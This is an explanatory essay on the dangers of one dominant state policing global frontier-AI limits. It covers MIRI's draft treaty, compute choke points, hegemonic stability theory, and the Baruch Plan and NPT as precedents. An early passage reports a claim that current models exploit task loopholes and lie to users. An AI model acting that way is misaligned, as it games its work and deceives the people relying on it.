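# Dangers of a single dominant power enforcing global limits on frontier AI

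## What it would mean for one state to police frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A growing number of researchers and public figures want governments to cap or stop that work worldwide. A worldwide cap needs an enforcer to detect and stop violations, and the strongest state is the obvious candidate. The United States is the usual example, but China or an international body that one government controls could also fill the role.

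### Compute, superintelligence and the case for limits

Developers train a frontier model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over a large body of data, which gradually adjusts the billions of numbers (the "weights") that determine how the model behaves. The processing power this takes is called compute, and for training it is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. According to the *Summary* of its proposed treaty, developers had by 2025 trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by twenty-five zeros), starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. Anyone can copy software, but advanced chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories.

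Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal reports that many leaders of the frontier laboratories believe it could arrive within three to five years if more compute keeps producing better models. Segal also reports that other researchers are more sceptical.

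The argument for limits starts from the fact that developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they can't set its goals directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. They argue that there might be no second chance to fix such a fault in a system much smarter than people, and that human extinction is a plausible result. How likely that is remains in dispute. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A halt also appeals to people with different worries, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, mass unemployment or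 a police state with perfect surveillance. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely.

The argument for making the limits global is that developers left outside them would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but company heads reason in much the same way. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 while warning that Chinese firms might eventually pull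 ahead. If this reasoning is right, a limit that binds only those who accept it will fail after a short delay, so someone has to deal with those who refuse.

### What global limits might look like: the MIRI draft

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its fifteen-article draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty serves here as the concrete model of AI limits because it specifies what would count as a violation and what would happen to the violator.

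The draft's core rule limits the size of training runs. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report its code, data and expected compute to an international technical body, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run on site. The technical body then monitors the run and can pause it. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft forbids training altogether. Post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model to sharpen its skills, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, presumably so that nobody can keep improving an existing model.

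These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, though neither was the largest model of its day. People could go on using existing AI, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The ceiling is this low because no one knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and setting it too high could be disastrous. A fixed ceiling also becomes less safe over time, because as algorithms improve, the same 10^24 FLOP can train a more capable model each year. The draft therefore allows the technical body to lower the thresholds, and allows its Director-General to do so in an emergency for up to thirty days without approval.

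A cap on training is hard to enforce if nobody can see the training, so the draft requires states to move every cluster of chips larger than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Working at half that rate, sixteen would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. Someone cheating with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore exceed the reporting threshold undetected, but would be unlikely to reach the banned level. Linking many small clusters together would be faster, but the draft also restricts research on that kind of distributed training.

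Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because, as MIRI notes, NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most important machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors at monitored sites would check what the chips were doing, and any facility that could not show it was obeying the rules would have to close.

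Hardware controls leave a large gap because research advances can substitute for a great many chips. The draft therefore also restricts research. Some topics would need review, and others would be banned, including training methods that would significantly advance general-purpose models toward superintelligence or sharply cut the compute they need. Medical, scientific and industrial applications would stay legal. Each country would set up or empower a domestic agency to enforce the restrictions, using methods such as interviews with researchers to check compliance. Monitoring what scientists work on is much more intrusive than counting chips. One precedent MIRI cites for it is the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946, under which some nuclear knowledge is classified from the moment someone thinks of it.

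The highest body is an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China. It decides unanimously, appoints the head of the technical body and can veto that body's decisions. When one signatory suspects another of a violation, the accused has five days to respond. If the Council confirms the violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Signatories with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence can also take "Protective Actions". These escalate from trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council to cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A state may attack only in an emergency or after trying everything else. It must explain itself publicly, limit harm to bystanders and stop once the offending work stops. The Council reviews whether the attack was necessary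 and proportionate.

The escalating enforcement measures also extend to states that never signed. Signatories have no duty to enforce the ban on these states, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. This brings the pact closer to a world police power, since it can be enforced on states that never consented to it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, burdening industry, and opening some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think it would open fewer than the present course. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

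### Who does the enforcing

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP does not determine who should police it. At least three arrangements could use the same thresholds, chip registers and sanctions, and the dangers differ greatly between them.

If a single state policed frontier AI, it would track the world's chips, judge whether the evidence against a suspect was good enough and choose the punishment. It might act under a treaty or on its own authority. This arrangement differs from others because the enforcer's own data centres would have no foreign inspectors with the power to halt a run.

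MIRI proposes that two rivals, the United States and China, enforce the limits together. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run, wherever it took place, and each country would keep checking the other with its own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust the other's word. The drawback is deadlock, since either country could block a decision. The unanimity rule may also protect them both, because if either attacked a facility without good cause, it could presumably veto any finding against itself.

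In the remaining arrangement, many states enforce the limits through a common body. The familiar model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, and MIRI borrows from it for the technical body in its draft. Such a body draws authority from its large membership, and having no weapons programme of its own lends weight to its accusations.

These arrangements are distinct on paper, but in practice an inspectorate can become one state's instrument. It depends on member states for intelligence, money, staff and, when a violator refuses to yield, force. If one member supplies most of these, the inspectorate may end up accusing whomever that member wants accused. Co-enforcement by two powers can also turn into enforcement by one. A party to the MIRI draft may leave on twelve months' notice, and if one of the two powers left before others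 had joined the Council, its rival would keep the registers, inspectors and legal powers.

### Is there a hegemon?

Here, a hegemon is a state so much stronger than the others that none of them can make it obey a rule. The strongest state is not a hegemon if another state can make it comply when it breaks the rule.

The United States comes close to dominance in compute. Segal estimates that it had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance as of May 2025, against 15% for China. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work, and cluster performance reflects what large groups of them can do together. The gap in output was narrower, with American developers producing forty notable models in 2024, Chinese developers fifteen and European ones three. These figures date quickly because the field changes by the month, and they describe a country's companies more than its government. Private investment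 in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A government must be able to direct the firms that own these resources before it can use them to enforce limits.

The United States has a fivefold lead in compute, but its leading developers are only about six months ahead of China's, if the estimate is about right. Segal calls the AI world bipolar. The United States is a hegemon in the full sense towards a middle-sized country that depends on imported chips, but towards China it is a stronger rival. No one can force Washington to accept a cap on training, and Washington cannot easily force one on Beijing. China fits the definition of a hegemon less well because it has a much smaller share of compute, yet it too could probably defy a rule that most of the world supported. "One state polices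 frontier AI" could therefore mean that the United States has outrun or coerced China, or that it polices everyone else and bargains with China.

### Where US–China talks stood in late 2026

The bargaining had begun, but only in a very limited way. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The White House's name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. It was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz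 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi urged closer coordination on safety risks and on keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Trump, however, told the summit that although AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). "We won't allow that to happen, frankly," he added. The next day his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two men had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that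 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that would work. American restrictions on chip exports remained a source of tension throughout, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

None of this limits what anyone may train, and both global AI limits and an enforcer for them are still only proposals. As of early December 2026, the two countries have no agreed ceiling on compute, no penalty for exceeding one and no inspectors in each other's data centres. MIRI sketches a gradual path to its treaty, in which secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs come early and binding limits come much later. The September channel is part of an early step on that path, but it does not include advance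 notice.

A single state that polices frontier AI may ignore the limits it imposes on others and turn a safety measure into a permanent lead in AI. Other countries may then stop regarding the limits as legitimate, organise against them, or go to war over them. The powers the state acquires to monitor the world's laboratories can also be used at home, by its leaders or by a small group that captures the state.

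## Why enforcement tends to fall to the strongest state

Stopping a violation of AI limits protects every country, including those that did nothing to help. Economists call this a public good because nobody can exclude a country from the benefit, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Each government would therefore prefer that another do the work. Hegemonic stability theory, which scholars of the world economy developed in the 1970s, explains why one very strong state might provide a public good anyway.

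### When one state pays for everyone

An open trading system, a dependable international currency and emergency lending all work as public goods. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger concluded that the slump of the 1930s went so deep because no country supplied these goods, as Britain was no longer able to and the United States was unwilling. Political scientists built on this idea and, according to *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, credited British dominance for the long life of the gold standard and American dominance for the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates, which lasted until 1971. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1996) says that the theory in its boldest form holds that a stable and open world economy requires a single great power.

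Suppose enforcing AI limits is worth B to the whole world and costs C. A state that receives a share s of the benefit gains sB, so it will pay for enforcement alone if sB > C. Let B be 100 and C be 30, in any unit. A state with a 40% share gains 40, for a net gain of 10. A state with a 10% share would gain only 10, for a net loss of 20, so it does nothing. In a world of one 40% state and six 10% states, the large state pays the full cost and each small state gains 10 without paying. Together, the small states gain 60, six times the large state's net gain. In a world of ten equal states, no state acts alone, even though enforcement would be worth 70 more than it costs.

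Protection from dangerous AI fits this model better than free trade does. Trade is only partly a public good, because a country can shut a particular neighbour's goods out of its market, whereas an enforcer that prevents a global catastrophe protects every country. Each state's share of the benefit is harder to judge. Larger economies usually gain more from trade, but human extinction would kill everyone in Portugal and the United States alike. If the danger is as grave as MIRI believes, dozens of governments would benefit enough to justify enforcing limits, but most of them couldn't do it. Portugal can't close a data centre on another continent, so its C is close to infinite. C is lowest for a state that already has worldwide intelligence services, a long military reach and some control over the supply of chips.

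A government's beliefs also matter, because B is only a guess about the future. In late 2026 the United States had more means of enforcement than any other state, but its president opposed curbs on AI. Kindleberger described the America of the 1930s in roughly the same way, as able to lead but unwilling.

### Benevolent and coercive hegemons

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two strands of the theory. In one, a benevolent hegemon pays for the public good and lets other states free-ride, like the 40% state above, while in the other, a coercive hegemon makes them contribute. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, described something close to the coercive kind, a dominant state that behaves rather like a government, taxing weaker states to pay for order and skewing the benefits in its own favor.

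Let R be the value of whatever the enforcer extracts from the others, which could be money, trade concessions, intelligence or customers for its own AI companies. The enforcer now gains from acting when sB + R > C, which can hold even when sB < C. A state with a 20% share gains only 20 from enforcement that costs 30, so it wouldn't act for that alone. If it can also extract 15, it comes out 5 ahead and acts. The others receive 80 in benefits and give up 15, so coercion at this level still leaves them 65 better off than they would be with no enforcement.

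If R rises to 90, the enforcer does better still, but the others give up 90 for a benefit of 80 and would be better off without enforcement. The enforcer would act even if the limits were worthless, with B at zero, as long as R exceeded 30. Its willingness to enforce is therefore poor evidence that the limits are useful or that it has set them at the right level. Its officials need not be cynical. When a rule both protects humanity and enriches their country, they have little reason to ask which of the two they are acting for.

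In Hausken and Plümper's model, a hegemon pays for a public good alone if forcing other states to help would cost more than they could contribute. Coercion becomes likelier as the good becomes more expensive. The model covers trade and exchange rates after the Second World War, but its reasoning also applies to enforcing limits on AI. Tracking the world's AI chips and investigating suspects would be expensive, and a state that controls things other countries can't do without can coerce them at little expense.

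A generous enforcer would have this power too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that even a benevolent hegemon with human-level AI would leave every other country's sovereignty "conditional". Countries that relied on the hegemon for a benefit would have to stay on good terms with it, because it could withdraw that benefit.

### Who holds the choke points

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained where much of this power comes from in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Newcomers to a global network tend to connect to the hub that already has the most users, so most of the traffic eventually runs through a few hubs, each in some country's territory. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what others are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut them off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

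Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to get paid for its exports. A state with a hub on its territory can use it this way only if it also has laws and agencies that can make the company running the hub obey.

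AI has several hubs of this kind, and they sit in different countries.

| Choke point | Main companies | Governments with direct authority | What a government could see | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | NVIDIA and other American firms | United States | Who buys AI chips | Chips, designs and design software |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan | How many chips exist, and for which customers | Production |
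| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Orders from chip makers | A part that every advanced AI chip needs |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Where the machines are | New machines, spare parts and servicing |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba in China | United States, China | Who rents compute, and how much | Rented compute |
| Access to frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; several Chinese developers | United States, China | Who uses a model, and often for what | Accounts |

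Hardware is the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. A couple of TSMC's plants make nearly all AI processors, using ASML's lithography machines. MIRI notes that China is trying to reproduce each step, but progress is slow. If China, the United States and America's close allies acted together, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Chips that outsiders already have would remain a problem for some time, though they wear out and become obsolete.

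No state controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States comes closest, partly because its reach extends to companies abroad. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, explain that it could restrict chip sales to China largely on its own authority because chip companies elsewhere depend on American design software and would lose it if they disobeyed. They doubt how long that will last, since every use of the threat gives other countries a reason to write their own software. The Dutch government could also do great damage to an American embargo by refusing to restrict ASML. American power over hardware therefore depends partly on a coalition that the United States leads.

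Restricting access to cloud services and models works much faster than restricting hardware. A cloud company can end a customer's session in minutes, while a chip embargo may take years to have an effect. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Lowy Institute argues that the abrupt loss of Anthropic's Mythos model showed that a foreign government can take away the best AI on a whim and leave users no recourse. It urges Australia to use its minerals and renewable energy potential as bargaining power.

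Cutting off access to a model, however, does not stop a foreign laboratory from training another one. It also fails against open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The ability to withhold access is mainly useful for putting pressure on governments that depend on the models, while control over chips and cloud services directly affects who can train them.

Choke points lower C, because a state that can withhold chips doesn't have to send bombers. They also raise R, because the state can just as easily use the threat that stops a forbidden training run to win a trade concession.

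### The case for a single enforcer

The best argument for having one enforcer is that it can act quickly. States of equal power normally cooperate because they expect retaliation if they cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this may fail with very powerful AI, because one successful violation could leave the violator too strong for anyone to punish. Other states would then have to discover the violation and disrupt the project before the forbidden system was finished. If they have only a few weeks to do so after discovering it, a government that can decide overnight has an advantage over a council whose members must first agree, although deciding that fast also leaves less time to find out that the evidence is wrong.

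Another reason Kindleberger wanted one stabiliser rather than a committee was that when several governments share a duty, each can wait for the others to act, and none has to answer for the failure. A single enforcer's threats may also be easier to believe, since a suspect can't escape by persuading one wavering member of a coalition to hold out.

Some prominent people in AI have concluded that a leading state or alliance should use its lead to hold others back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should reach superintelligence first. A comfortable lead would give it time to make the technology safe, and it could then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build their own. Dario Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply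 chain, block or delay its adversaries' access, and reward countries that sided with it. In both plans the leader keeps building while it restrains everyone else, so they are only partly arguments for AI limits.

MIRI wants the coalition's own members to stop frontier AI development too. Countries that joined would get supervised compute for approved uses, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and face import bans on their AI services. A scientist who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. MIRI's founding coalition includes both the United States and China, so the proposal would concentrate power without making a single state dominant.

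Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the idea of concentrated control differently, by finding faults in the alternatives. Professional norms, such as scientists' agreements on what to publish, are too weak when breaking them could make a company rich or a country powerful. National regulation is weakened when countries can gain by lowering their standards. A non-proliferation regime, which lets a few powers keep a technology and stops its spread to others, has the best historical record, but those powers can still race one another.

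The remaining option is verified limits on everyone, and the record is discouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms treaties going back to 1868 and found no clear case in which the major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons in 1972, but they still had nuclear weapons. The treaty also had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The United States accepted limits on missile defences in the same year, then withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

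They therefore draw on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the American government in 1946, which concluded that inspection alone could not keep countries safe from nuclear weapons and proposed that an international body control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The AI version would give such a body control over the supply of advanced chips. The body would need to check only whether anyone else had large numbers of chips, which is far less intrusive than judging what every data centre is computing. It might also get so far ahead that nobody thought challenging it was worth the expense.

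The 1946 plan failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that a state or group of states could capture a body like this and shut others out of its benefits. They think it is too soon to choose an approach, but rate non-proliferation the most feasible. They treat dominance by a single country as a separate possibility, with more serious ethical problems. They note that the United States showed restraint when it alone had nuclear weapons, but see no reason to expect the same of whoever first builds transformative AI. Their argument favours centralising control, but anyone who wants Washington or Beijing to hold that control still has to show why a shared body couldn't do the work.

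### Whether a small group could do it instead

The standard reply to hegemonic stability theory is that several states can share the cost. Suppose B is still 100, C is still 30, and the two largest states each have a 25% share. Neither will pay 30 alone to gain 25, but if they pay 15 each, both come out 10 ahead. Even among ten equal states, any four could each pay 7.5 for a benefit of 10. A hegemon may therefore be sufficient for enforcement but not necessary.

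Snidal made this argument formally. The theory works only if the issue is a public good and states cannot act collectively, and he thought they often could. He also used simple models to show that a hegemon's decline can lead to more cooperation, more fairly shared. For example, suppose enforcement can vary in amount rather than being all or nothing. A state that receives 40% of the benefit stops hiring inspectors once the next one costs it more than 40% of that inspector's value to the world. A group that together receives 70% will hire more. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, found Snidal's defence of his conclusion ill-founded but supported the conclusion with a different model.

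Robert Keohane came to a similar view from history. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he accepted that a hegemon can help to create order, as the United States had after the Second World War. He thought that by the 1980s it had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy. But he still expected cooperation to be possible, as he recalled in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016). Institutions help states to see who is cheating and to keep making bargains, so the rules can remain in force after the state that wrote them loses its dominance.

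International rules may be harder to establish than to maintain. Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025), in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, conclude from a model of world trade that moving from rule by power to rule by law requires a hegemon. Weaker leaders may then uphold the law because they expect to lose their dominance and will want the law's protection when they do. This works only if leadership changes hands often enough. A state that expected AI to keep it permanently dominant would have no such motive.

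Countries can also fail for a time to share the job, even when all of them would gain from sharing it. Hausken and Plümper divide the post-war decades into periods and rank the outcomes for the United States and its partners in each. Until about 1950, American leadership suited both sides best. After that, the United States would have preferred to share the cost, while its partners preferred that it keep leading alone. From around 1970, leading alone was the worst outcome for the United States and joint leadership was the best, but the two sides took about five years to reach it. In the meantime nobody led, and the Bretton Woods system collapsed. These rankings are Hausken and Plümper's interpretation, not measurements. Still, a five-year gap in enforcement would be very dangerous in a field where the leading countries may be only six months apart.

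The case for a single enforcer is strongest when violations are hard to spot early and quick to complete, because a group of states might still be arguing when the forbidden system is ready. The case is weakest when the suspect is another great power, because even if Washington decides quickly, it can't count on stopping China without unacceptable harm. Limits that bind both countries therefore need China's consent.

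## How the enforcer exempts itself from the limits

A state strong enough to stop every other country from training a forbidden AI system can usually train one itself, because nobody can stop it. Self-exemption is the enforcer's freedom, written or unwritten, from the limits it imposes on others. Much of this freedom follows from the enforcer's role, so it doesn't require bad faith.

### Why exemption comes with the job

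If Portugal broke a global cap on training, the United States could cut off its supply of chips. Portugal could only complain, alone or with others, if the United States broke the cap, so American compliance would be voluntary.

The enforcer would also control most of the evidence, because satellite images, intercepted messages and chip sales records would come mainly from its own agencies and companies. Those agencies have little reason to investigate their own government, and even less to publish what they find. International inspectors who rely on them for leads will mostly investigate other countries, so a violation by the enforcer might never lead to an accusation.

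The enforcer can also argue that it needs better AI than anyone it polices. The American delegate Bernard Baruch made a version of this argument in 1946, when he proposed a world authority for atomic energy. In his speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the authority "must itself be the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge", since otherwise it could not recognise misuse.

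For AI, the argument is only partly convincing. The methods in MIRI's draft treaty for finding violators, such as chip records, electricity use and whistleblowers, don't require a smarter model, and an enforcer could keep the models it already had. It would have more need of a stronger model if a hidden laboratory found a much more efficient way to train AI and overtook those models. That would be a reason to keep a stronger system in reserve, but not necessarily in the hands of one state, and Baruch wanted to give the lead to an international body.

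### Four routes around one clause

Suppose that a hundred countries sign a treaty containing this invented clause:

> No Party shall train an AI system using more than 10^24 FLOP.

A written exemption would add "except the Enforcing State" to the treaty. Few governments would sign anything so blunt, so the drafters might instead exempt "any Party that had trained a system above 10^25 FLOP" by a certain date. This sounds neutral, but if the date were early enough, only the United States would qualify. Other countries can at least see a written exemption and demand something in return for it.

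An exception for defensive or safety research would allow larger training runs "where necessary to detect violations, counter prohibited systems or make AI safe". These purposes are sensible, but a model that can find software weaknesses to repair can also find weaknesses to attack, and researchers may have to build a more capable model to learn whether it would deceive people. If the enforcer decides which of its own projects qualify, it can use the exception for almost any of them.

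One precedent is the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which permits work for protective purposes. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called the work defensive and therefore legal, but some arms control experts thought it broke the treaty. Earlier that year the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections.

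The enforcer can evade the limits without changing their wording by signing the agreement and then secretly training a prohibited system at a classified site. An annex that bars inspectors from "facilities essential to national security" might help it hide the site. A data centre is hard to hide if someone else tracks the chips, but the enforcer may keep the chip register itself, and could then leave a shipment out.

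The enforcer can also choose a threshold that suits it. If its best model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, its negotiators could propose a limit of 10^27, which would let it build another model of that size while most other countries lacked the chips to come close. They could also exclude post-training from the count if their companies were ahead in it.

Even a strict limit can favour the countries that built large models first. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the United States and China would keep the larger models they already had, but a latecomer could not legally train an equivalent. The ceiling would still stop both powers from training anything above it, whereas a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would barely affect the enforcer.

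### The Baruch Plan

Baruch presented his plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Most of it came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. An Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch added penalties for violators. The report had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

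The most contentious issue was the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge only after governments had agreed on a system of control, the system was working and penalties had been set up. Other countries would have to reveal their secrets much sooner, because one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had, then abandon the process and keep its bombs.

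American officials had not decided whether to destroy the bombs at all. The US Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) records a discussion on 22 August between Baruch's team and senior officers. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had not definitely committed to destroying its stock, although the public seemed to think it had. General Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the stages would take at least five years. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep some bombs "in trust" for the UN Security Council, but Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's advisers, doubted that other nations would accept this.

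Kenney also suggested that the UN's Military Staff Committee certify whether countries had met the conditions for each stage. He liked this partly because the committee reported to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The veto would have let the United States block a finding that it was time for it to disarm.

Meanwhile, Baruch campaigned publicly against the veto. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could block the punishment of a violator, including itself. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debate. But most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow, so without a veto they could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, possibly with an atomic attack. In theory they could also have voted to punish the United States, but until the plan's last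 stage only the United States would have had atomic bombs. Some American critics thought the dispute pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it however the UN voted.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty's taking effect. Each would pass its own laws against violations within six months, and the veto would remain. Measures to ensure compliance would come afterwards.

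Both sequences required one side to make itself vulnerable first. The United States was rapidly demobilising while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it relied on the bomb to make up the difference. If it had accepted Gromyko's sequence, it would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes President Truman's refusal to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm.

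The order of steps in Baruch's plan looked just as dangerous from Moscow. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, tried to explain why in a letter to the president that July, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946). He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb, long-range bombers and bases near their coast while they had none of these. In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, he also compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

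The two sides moved a little closer on inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. The Soviet delegation later agreed that inspection of mines and nuclear fuel plants could begin at the same time. But Gromyko still complained at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) that the Americans refused to discuss a date for inspecting the fuel plants.

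On 31 December 1946 ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. A fairer sequence might not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American government had also lost hope by mid-1946 and kept talking mainly for propaganda. They also doubt that Moscow would have tolerated any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington.

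An AI treaty would raise the same question of who goes first. If other countries had to register all their chips before the enforcer stopped training, the enforcer would learn where its rivals' compute was and could then find reasons to delay stopping its own training.

### Two classes of state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI, with no deadline, that the parties will negotiate in good faith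 towards disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection rules are also unequal. Non-nuclear members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. These five have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, but they choose the sites and leave out their weapons programmes.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its 1974 nuclear test led exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. The United States later wanted India as a partner, partly to offset China. In 2008 it lobbied the group heavily and had enough influence to get the rules changed so that members could sell India civilian nuclear technology. India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection but kept its weapons, and it received much the same trade benefit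 as countries that had given up the bomb to qualify for it.

American and Russian arsenals have shrunk enormously since the Cold War, but the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty's Article VI took effect. In 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely to protest the lack of progress on disarmament. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

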